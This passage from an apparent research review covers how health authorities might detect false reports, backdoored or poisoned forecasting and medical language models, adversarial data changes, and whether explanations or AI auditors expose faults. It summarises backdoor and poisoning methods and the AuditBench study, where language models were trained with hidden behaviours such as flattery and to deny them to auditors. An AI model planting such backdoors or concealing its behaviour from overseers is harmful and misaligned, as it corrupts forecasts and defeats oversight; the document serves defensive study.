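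The authority updates its beliefs with this rule:

P(θ | m) ∝ P(m | θ) × P(θ) × exp(−λ × D(θ))

Here θ is a person's true behaviour and m is the report. The first factor is how likely someone with that behaviour is to make that report, and the second is how common the behaviour is. D(θ) is the expected squared gap between actual admissions and the admissions the behaviour implies, and λ sets the weight given to this gap. The ∝ sign means the authority rescales the results to add up to 1.

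In the invented town, when a person claims to wear a mask, the weight is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 for wearing one and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for not wearing one. Without hospital data, the claim is 53% likely to be true. If admissions are much higher than expected with widespread mask-wearing, the last factor might halve the first weight and leave the second unchanged. The weights are then 0.20 and 0.36, and the probability falls to 36%.

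The simulation assumes that 5–15% of reports about vaccination and 40–80% of those about masks are deceptive. The range for masks is plausible. If everyone seen wearing a mask in Kenya also reported wearing one, the correction formula implies that 73% of people seen without masks claimed always to wear one, or 86% if answers of "sometimes" are included. The range for vaccination less clearly measures lying, because late records and incomplete registries also affected the studies it is based on.

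Su and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with 10,000 simulated people over 26 weeks. An epidemic counts as under control when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The table shows the week when this happened.

| Reports | Few vaccinated or masked at the start | More vaccinated and masked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some false | Week 24 | Week 9 |
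| Everyone claims to comply | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

When everyone claims to comply, the reports contain no information, but the authority still gained control in one of the two scenarios because it could react to hospital admissions. Control also came about seven weeks later when more people did not answer and the rest were honest. Changing the rewards for lying delayed it by about two weeks.

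The simulation uses the recommended levels of vaccination and masking as the actual levels in the next week's epidemic, so it assumes that even people who lie about masks adopt them when the authority asks. That assumption is generous, because in Uganda free masks and a public campaign barely changed what people did. The order of the three outcomes is therefore more believable than the number of weeks.

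Su and colleagues also tested the method on 27 weeks of real US vaccination and hospital data, to which they added artificial false reports. Compared with the best alternative, the method reduced the error in estimated vaccination by about 72% when misreporting depended on risk, 34% when it was persistent and 21% when it was coordinated. It did no better than simpler methods when errors were random. When the bias drifted over time, methods that treated the reports as accurate did better. The test shows that the correction can work if misreporting has the expected pattern, but it does not show how often real misreporting has that pattern.

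### Finding the false source in a blended estimate

Surveillance systems increasingly combine sources that vary in quality. The design by Alzahrani and colleagues would train AI models on case reports, social media, weather data and environmental sensors, among other sources. If one source supplies false data, officials have to find out which one.

Suppose a model estimates infections as a weighted average of three sources, each of which would normally show 1,000. This week the estimate is 880. Any of the following false figures could be responsible:

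| Source | Weight | Figure that lowers the estimate to 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reports | 0.5 | 760 |
| Household survey | 0.3 | 600 |
| Social media | 0.2 | 400 |

An official who can see the inputs and weights will notice the odd figure and know how much it matters. If the official sees only the output of 880, there is no way to tell which source changed or whether infections really fell. With black-box access, the official could change one input at a time and work out the weights from the outputs. That is much harder with a complex model, where the effect of one source may depend on all the others.

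Hidden weights probably delay the discovery of false reports, but this is an inference. None of these studies tested whether officials find a false source sooner when they can see the weights. Blending sources can also limit the harm, because a false source with a small weight has little effect. If the model learns from the false reports too, they become poisoned training data and may affect forecasts even after the reports stop.

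If officials could see how much weight a model gives each data source, they would know which sources they could still use as independent checks. If hospital admissions already make up half of an estimate, for example, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Seeing the weights would not have revealed the missing deaths in New York or the low mask use in Kenya. To find those, someone had to ask the nursing homes or watch people on the street.

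## Tampered models: theory and laboratory tests

False reports corrupt a forecast before the model runs, but a health authority can also have accurate data and an altered model. If somebody changes the model after approval, comparing its file with a stored copy of the approved version reveals the change at once. An alteration that a supplier or an intruder made before delivery is much harder to find.

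Such an alteration may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular property, called the trigger. For example, a flu model could work normally but halve its forecast whenever a certain pattern appears in the latest hospital data. Theorists have proved that no practical test finds every backdoor, but have also found conditions under which an authority can limit the harm or reconstruct the trigger. In laboratory tests, tampered models often looked normal on ordinary data.

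### Why random queries miss rare behaviour

An authority with black-box access can try many inputs and look for odd outputs. If a share p of all inputs triggers the hidden behaviour, the chance that n random queries include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Inputs that trigger the behaviour | Chance of hitting one in 10,000 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 299 |
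| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | About 3 million |

Ordinary use is no better at exposing the tampering. Weekly forecasts for 52 states and territories add up to about 2,700 a year, so a one-in-a-million trigger would appear by chance about once in 370 years. An attacker who can put the trigger into the data can activate it deliberately.

A query also helps only if the tester can tell that the output is wrong. Nobody knows the correct forecast for an invented epidemic, so the tester would need a trusted model for comparison.

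In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In certain cases, this holds even when the tester has the full model and its training data. They concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk, and they called for defences that do not depend on detection.

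### Limiting the harm without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing backdoors without detecting them. The method queries the model on random inputs and uses those answers to work out the answer for the input that matters, rather than relying on the model's direct answer to it.

The simplest case is a straight-line relationship. Suppose next week's admissions are always 50 plus 3 times a wastewater reading. This week's reading is 50, so the forecast should be 200, but a backdoor makes the model return 80. The authority instead queries the model with readings of 20 and 30 and gets 110 and 140. The forecast rises by 3 per unit, so extending the line to a reading of 50 gives 200.

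The random queries may hit corrupted inputs. If 5% of inputs are corrupted, at most 10% of random pairs contain a corrupted input. To guard against this, the authority can draw 11 fresh pairs and take the median of the 11 answers. The median can be wrong only if at least six pairs contain a corrupted input, which has a probability of about 0.03%.

Real models have many inputs. For these models, the method picks two points that lie on a straight line with the input in question, chosen so that each point alone looks like a random ordinary input. The common defence instead queries inputs close to the suspicious one, where an attacker may have corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

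The accuracy requirement is a serious obstacle for disease forecasting. With n inputs, the basic guarantee requires the model's ordinary errors to be 20n times smaller than the error the authority will accept in the final answer. An authority that uses 10 inputs and wants an answer within 20 admissions would need a model that is usually right to within 0.1 admissions, which is far more accurate than any epidemic forecast. A refined version of the guarantee tolerates random noise in the data, and its errors grow more slowly, but it still assumes that the underlying relationship is linear.

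Goldwasser and colleagues note that a defender can always ignore the supplied model and train a new one, so their method has to take fewer resources than retraining. Where a disease follows such a simple pattern, a health department could probably fit its own model easily. The work is more useful as evidence that removal without detection is possible in principle than as a tool for surveillance.

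### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding training examples with chosen labels (the answers the model is supposed to learn). *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who uses only the labels cannot make the trigger impossible to reconstruct.

For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model must have learned the trigger rule from labelled examples during training. An authority with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the authority cannot reconstruct it, but the attacker also cannot plant it through such training.

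Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed phrase whenever a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. An easy rule depended on one position in the list, and a hard rule on all 16. A defender then trained a copy of the original model to recognise the trigger, using the same number of examples. The table shows each side's accuracy, in per cent, at separating triggers from other inputs. Guessing would give 50%.

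| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52 | 48–54 | 49–51 | 49–51 |
| 100 | 53–62 | 51–59 | 48–51 | 49–51 |
| 1,000 | 68–83 | 67–79 | 49–52 | 50–52 |
| 10,000 | 86–94 | 85–93 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

The attacker and defender improved together with the easy rule. With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defender did no better than chance on new ones. Kaneko also tried three published kinds of backdoor, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word choice. The attacker's accuracy was 79–90% and the defender's was 80–88%.

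The examples are hard to get. Kaneko suggests finding them through deliberate testing and investigations after an incident. In one experiment, the defender used an existing tool to search the tampered model for likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger combined one or two pieces of text. It usually needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed at ten.

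A health authority would find this harder. The language models produced a conspicuous phrase whenever the backdoor was active, so labelling the examples was easy. A forecast of 160 admissions instead of 200 contains no such phrase, and an authority may have only a few suspicious weeks to work with.

| Condition | Limiting harm (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Reconstructing the trigger (Kaneko) |
|---|---|---|
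| Access | Black-box | White-box, plus knowledge of the training procedure |
| Data | The true pattern is close to a straight line, a polynomial or another simple function, and the inputs follow a known distribution | As many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution |
| Model | Accurate on average, which the authority can test | Works without consulting an outside service |
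| Backdoors covered | Any that leave average accuracy intact | Only those planted through labels |

Kaneko's result is consistent with the 2022 proof because undetectable backdoors enter by other routes, with the attacker either editing the model directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that an attacker has tailored to a secret.

### The dispute over audit access

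In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum. They argue that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so only tests of the finished model show what it does. They compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car. The tests are easy to repeat, protect trade secrets, still work after the supplier redesigns the model, and can cover situations that have not yet happened.

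Cen and Alur add that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only of the inputs the auditor tried. They accept that black-box audits cannot show some things, such as what the developers intended and whether they followed good practice.

They also describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If an authority presumes that a model is sound, 10,000 normal answers give it no reason to reject that presumption. If the supplier must instead show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a million is corrupted, it would need about three million normal answers.

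Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors. With white-box access, auditors can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. They can also change values inside the model, or train it a little further to bring out dormant behaviour. Access to the training data lets them look for planted examples.

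Suppliers may fear leaks, but Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. A supplier can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditors' programs there, or invite auditors to a secure site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

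The access an auditor needs depends on the fault. A fault that affects one input in 100 will probably appear within 300 queries, so black-box access may be enough if the auditor can recognise a wrong answer. For rare triggers, Casper and colleagues have the stronger case, although the 2022 proof means that even white-box access does not guarantee detection.

An authority could instead check the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove that it had correctly run an agreed training program with random numbers from the client. Such a proof would require much more computing than the training alone. The method also works only if the client already knows which program it wants, so it doesn't help a health department that is paying for a supplier's expertise.

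### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing false or deliberately chosen examples in a model's training data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, explain why accuracy tests can miss it. Large neural networks can memorise poisoned examples and still perform well on ordinary inputs, and their training datasets are too big for anyone to check every entry.

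Simple models are vulnerable too. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, poisoned linear regression models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In a case study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attack changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of those patients by 359%. Although anyone can read such a model's formula, it does not show which records produced the weights.

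This attack was meant to make the predictions worse for everyone, so a test on clean patient records would probably have exposed it, though a test on records from the same poisoned source might not have.

The team's defence, TRIM, is a form of robust training, which tries to learn a sound model from partly false data. Suppose nine records indicate a dose of 5 mg and a false tenth record indicates 50 mg. The average is 9.5 mg, but it falls to 5 mg if the record furthest from it is dropped. TRIM does much the same with a fitted line, repeatedly setting aside the points that fit worst. Its mean squared error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and was far lower than with earlier methods designed mainly for random errors.

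In surveillance, this defence might discard data that officials need, because the first weeks of an unusual outbreak also fit the old pattern badly. Jagielski and colleagues tested the defence on health care, loan and housing data, where this problem is less likely to arise.

In the most relevant recent test of forecasting models, *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three neural models trained on traffic, weather and electricity data. In the standard setup, the attacker tampered with 30% of the data series at 3% of the time points. The attacker also had to insert a trigger into the live data later to make the model forecast a chosen pattern.

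The researchers adapted 13 existing defences, most of them designed for classifiers, and added their own, TimeGuard. The table gives results for the stronger of two attacks on the traffic data, averaged over the three models. The last column shows how far the forecasts were from the attacker's chosen pattern when the trigger was present, so a higher number is better.

| Defence | Error on ordinary data | Distance from the attacker's pattern |
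|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out suspicious examples (three methods) | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 |
| Repairing the trained model with clean data (three methods) | 18.6–18.9 | 18.2–19.7 |
| Best existing defence, also with clean data | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

The undefended model's triggered forecasts were closer to the attacker's pattern than its ordinary forecasts were to the true values. It also had the lowest error on ordinary data, so an authority that chose between these models by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the working backdoor.

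Filtering failed because most of the series in each example were untouched and hid the signs of tampering in the rest. Defences that looked for examples with unusual training errors also failed, because the models soon learned the poisoned examples just as well as the clean ones. TimeGuard judges each series separately. It starts training on the data that look most reliable and gradually adds more. Unlike the best existing defences, it does not need a trusted clean dataset.

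Three of the 13 defences are meant to detect triggers while the model is in use. A good detector should rank a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, and guessing would do this 50% of the time. Across the three datasets and two attacks, the defences did so 30% to 61% of the time. One detector also took 278 seconds to process 200 traffic inputs that the model alone handled in 2.5 seconds.

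### Small changes to the latest data

An attacker can also alter the data a model receives instead of the model itself. This resembles false reporting, except that the attacker chooses the changes that most affect the model's output. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six general-purpose forecasting models on data from several fields, including health care. One was Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, which its developers tried on European respiratory forecasts.

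The researchers limited how many figures they could change and by how much. Small changes were enough to reverse a forecast's trend, make the forecast drift, or scale it up or down. They ran the attacks both with full access to the models and by only querying them, so keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it.

The models were most sensitive to changes in the most recent figures. In surveillance, officials expect these figures to change, so a small alteration could pass for a late report.

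Robust training can help against such changes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) altered data on household electricity use and hard-disk failures. The changes were hard to see but made the forecasts much worse. Training on altered examples and strengthening the networks' layers cut the error by 72% for electricity and 95% for hard disks. However, this training prepares a model for the changes its developers expect, and an attacker may choose others.

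Another defence adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts, so that a small change to the input has little effect. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, extended this defence to forecasts with ranges, the kind that Forecast Hubs collect. They proved limits on how far certain input changes can shift such a forecast, and found in experiments that the defence made forecasts more robust to attack. The guarantee does not cover backdoors, because an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its forecasts for all the noisy copies.

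### False facts in medical language models

Attackers can also poison language models that read clinical notes or news reports for a health department. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by planting false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2025), even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025), a company article about the study, gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data.

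The study's supplement shows that names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms in the dataset, while terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most common. There would be fewer true statements to offset a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine, which may help explain why so little false text was needed.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, another summary, calls for checks that go beyond conventional benchmarks. Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The comparison could catch a false claim about a treatment, but it would not work for a forecast, because no database contains next week's admissions.

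An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its parameters directly instead of poisoning its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, and tested the method on 1,025 facts (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024). The model performed as well as before on other tasks, so a general test of its abilities would not have revealed the change. Kaneko's result does not cover such direct edits, but if the original developer has published the model, a health department can check for them by comparing its copy with the original file.

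### No test found on an epidemic forecaster

A short search found no published test of a backdoor or poisoned training data in an epidemic forecasting model. The closest was the simulation by Su and colleagues, which concerns false survey reports rather than a tampered model. The results for traffic, weather and electricity show what can happen to similar neural networks, but epidemic data can be sparser. Traffic sensors produce readings every few minutes, while a flu dataset may have one figure a week for each state.

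This could make poisoning easier to notice. Suppose a model learns from five years of weekly admissions in 52 states and territories. At the rates that Nguyen and colleagues used, an attacker would have to tamper with the data at about 8 dates in about 16 places, overwriting several weeks each time. An agency with snapshots of the data could see that old figures had changed and check them against hospital registers. But a supplier that trains the model itself could poison its own copy of the data and leave the official figures untouched. The agency would need the supplier's training data to detect this.

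## Experiments on whether explanations and internal inspection expose faults

Experiments give only modest support for officials relying on explanations to check forecasts they doubt. In a US study of 457 clinicians, biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations did not clearly reduce the loss. AI auditors have found many faults that researchers planted in models, mostly by querying the models rather than inspecting their internals.

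### How a Shapley value is calculated

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common type uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the SHAP method shows how much each input contributed to the difference between a given prediction and an average one.

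Suppose a model forecasts flu admissions from emergency visits and a wastewater reading. Both are high this week, and the forecast is 200. The method needs four figures:

| Inputs set to this week's values | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Emergency visits only | 140 |
| Wastewater only | 120 |
| Both | 200 |

Where an input is not set to this week's value, the method tries its values from other weeks and averages the forecasts. Adding emergency visits first raises the forecast by 40, from 100 to 140. Adding them after wastewater raises it by 80, from 120 to 200. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

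visits = ½ × (140 − 100) + ½ × (200 − 120) = 60

wastewater = ½ × (120 − 100) + ½ × (200 − 140) = 40

The baseline and the two contributions add up to the forecast: 100 + 60 + 40 = 200. With more inputs, the method averages over every order of adding them. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software takes shortcuts.

The next table shows how the explanation would change if something went wrong.

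| Situation | Baseline | Visits | Wastewater | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, complete data | 100 | +60 | +40 | 200 |
| Somebody multiplies every output by 0.8 | 80 | +48 | +32 | 160 |
| Late reports make visits look average | 100 | 0 | +20 | 120 |
| A backdoor halves the forecast when a pattern appears in the visits | 100 | −25 | +25 | 100 |

If somebody multiplies every output by 0.8, visits still account for 60% of the rise above the baseline, so the explanation looks normal unless the official has kept an older one with a baseline of 100. When reports are late, the zero for visits correctly describes what the model did with its data, but the official cannot tell whether visits were really average. The backdoor does leave a clue, because the explanation shows a high number of visits lowering the flu forecast, which should not happen.

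### Early experiments on noticing mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula was the model itself, not a post hoc explanation. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high.

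In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. If the formula made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula did no measurable harm.

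*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test with medical staff. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased ones. Half the clinicians also saw explanations of the advice. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

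| AI advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, and they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians could see this sign of the fault, but it did not help them recover from the model's bad advice.

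### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results from newer studies are mixed. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were slightly more accurate when AI predictions came with explanations. They averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone (95% interval 77.0–82.6%) and 82.7% with explanations as well (80.3–85.0%). Explanations helped 34 of the dermatologists, but 20 did worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain in accuracy among 116 participants.

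*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Explanations could raise the average simply by persuading people to follow good advice more often. The cases with wrong advice matter most for detecting faults, but there is less evidence about them.

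In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), users tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs. Wrong AI advice lowered their confidence by 0.154 points with explanations and by 0.056 without. A larger drop is desirable when the advice is wrong, but the standard errors were large. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (2025) found that seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer could move readers towards the right one, even when the readers had also started with a wrong answer.

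*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) warns of the opposite effect, citing evidence that richer explanations can make people rely more on AI even when the explanations are wrong. It also cites evidence that people rely on AI less if they must first form their own judgement, which fits the third apartment experiment.

Professional experience only partly protects against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

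### Evidence from public health officials

Public health staff have taken part in far fewer studies. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three Pennsylvania county health departments a map of predicted overdose risk. The model behind the map used 20 variables, mostly from prescription records, and a chart showed each variable's average Shapley value for each area.

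One official noticed that opioid dosage, which should increase risk, had a negative value in some areas. The researchers suggested that prescribers might already be allowing for the danger of high doses, so fewer of those patients died. The chart gave the official reason to question the model but could not show whether it was faulty. The same would be true of the negative value for visits in the backdoor example.

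One official asked why the risk score did not fall when its most important factor improved. Sivaraman and colleagues explain that other variables change at the same time and that the chart of Shapley values averages over many patients. Shapley values explain only how a score differs from a baseline, but the officials expected the chart to show what was driving the score up or down. The researchers held discussions of 30 to 45 minutes and planted no errors, so they did not measure whether the chart helped officials detect faults.

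Officials can sometimes notice a fault in a model without an explanation of its output. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public health experts had five minutes to make a flu forecast and give their reasons. A computer model assigned substantial probability to a peak of fewer than 200 hospitalisations, which the experts correctly considered unlikely. However, the study had no comparison group of non-experts.

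Outside health, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested explanations on people working with sales forecasts. The explanations helped both researchers and practitioners understand why large errors occurred, but did not change either group's trust in the model. This result is useful for a review after the season, but less so for an official reading next week's forecast, who does not yet know whether it is wrong.

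The percentages from clinical studies should not be applied to epidemiologists. A clinician in an experiment judges one patient in a few minutes, whereas an epidemiologist can compare a forecast with other models and past weeks and will soon know the outcome, which should make errors easier to notice. However, an X-ray usually contains evidence of the right diagnosis, while no current data can show next week's admissions. Epidemiologists probably face the same general risk, because they too may follow a plausible number, and an explanation helps only readers who know what a sound one looks like.

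In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers made false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, then gave them to clinicians without revealing that they were false. A similar direct test on epidemiologists would not be hard to design. A health department could show its staff old forecasts, some of them altered, and count how many of the altered ones they caught.

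### Misleading explanations

Explanations can be wrong or deceptive. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding that one method produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another study, explanations with no real content earned about as much trust as genuine ones.

Someone who controls a model or the explanation software can also deliberately make a faulty model look reasonable, so an explanation from the supplier is not independent evidence. The health department can reduce this risk by running the explanation method itself and choosing the comparison weeks, which determine the baseline. Some risk remains because the supplier still controls the model.

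### Auditors searching for planted faults

Some researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a large language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the versions not to admit the behaviour when asked.

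The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. It rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which needed only black-box access and used a further model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people may be able to name. The table compares chat alone with the average of five internal tools for the model versions trained less strongly against confessing.

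| How the version learned its behaviour | Chat alone | With internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| From example conversations | 33.5% | 34.4% |

For versions with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

Internal inspection made a large difference in some cases. The auditor detected a version's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15.

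Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, or followed false leads from noisy tools. The auditor was a small model, so a stronger one may make better use of the same evidence. The auditor was also told that each version had a hidden behavior, which a health department usually would not know.

A test on medical prediction models is more relevant to forecasting models, which do not hold conversations. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, for example from 50% to 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump at some age or blood pressure.

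GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times with only black-box access. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96% (95% interval 80–99%). A script the researchers wrote to detect these types of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

False alarms were the main weakness. The auditor reported an average of 17.3 problems per audit of a clean model and 10.0 per audit of a flawed one, so a long list of problems did not indicate tampering. Of the 1,089 reports a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something that was present but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model.

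The order of the list was more informative. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was listed first. In the 24 audits of clean models, the first item passed the check only six times. A department could have a program check the first few items before anyone spends time on the rest.

For the two clean neural networks, the auditor's description matched the model's predictions almost equally well whether or not the auditor saw the parameters. Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which used simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights, also found that AI auditors that could run calculations did as well without seeing the weights.

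These results apply to large flaws that affect many patients, not to backdoors with rare triggers. The groups with lowered risk made up 6–13% of the training data. The instructions also named the three types of problem to look for.

### Looking inside forecasting models

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model. The analysis separated the model's activity at six points into 49,152 features, of which only 17% matched a recognisable pattern such as a trend or a seasonal cycle.

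Mishra then switched features off and measured the forecast error with a score closely related to the WIS. Switching off 64 features in a middle layer raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Doing the same in a later layer lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73, although far more of the features there had labels. An auditor who studied only easily named features could therefore miss the ones that most affect the forecast.

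Mishra also reports that switching off any single feature made forecasts worse in all 392 tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the largest set of tests, switching off each of 200 features raised the error by nearly the same amount, about 2.4. The procedure itself probably caused the increase, since it replaces the model's internal values with an approximate copy before switching off any feature.

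By contrast, *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) found that changing the dominant features of another forecasting model, PatchTST, barely changed its forecasts. The method can therefore find features without giving an auditor control over the output. *TSAE* (2026) also cautions that a feature that changes the forecast does not necessarily cause anything in the real world. In surveillance, a feature that responds to rising emergency visits might work perfectly even if the visit data were false.

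Mishra planted no fault and used no epidemic data. A search found no published study in which auditors looked inside an epidemic model for a planted fault. According to *A Review of Graph Neural Networks in Epidemic Modeling* (2024), developers of such models had given the subject little attention. Models that combine a neural network with equations for disease spread relied mainly on the equations for explanations.

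### The dispute over post hoc explanations in medicine

Critics of post hoc explanations, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want models that people can understand from the start. As Hatherley and colleagues describe her argument, an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Other critics call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy users' wish to understand without giving them real understanding.

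The stroke study shows a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, but they had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's formula accounted for 95.9% with 42 terms. Even descriptions that match a model's predictions this closely can miss a rare fault.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations also differ from how they reached their judgements, yet doctors rely on them. Science also uses simplified models that are not literally true. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed good advice and overruled bad advice more often.

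Hatherley and colleagues also recommend telling users about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, and making them wait or judge the case themselves before they see the AI's answer. Their argument is a good defence of explanations as an aid to decisions, but a weaker case for using them to audit a model, since the researchers accept that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on misleading patterns.

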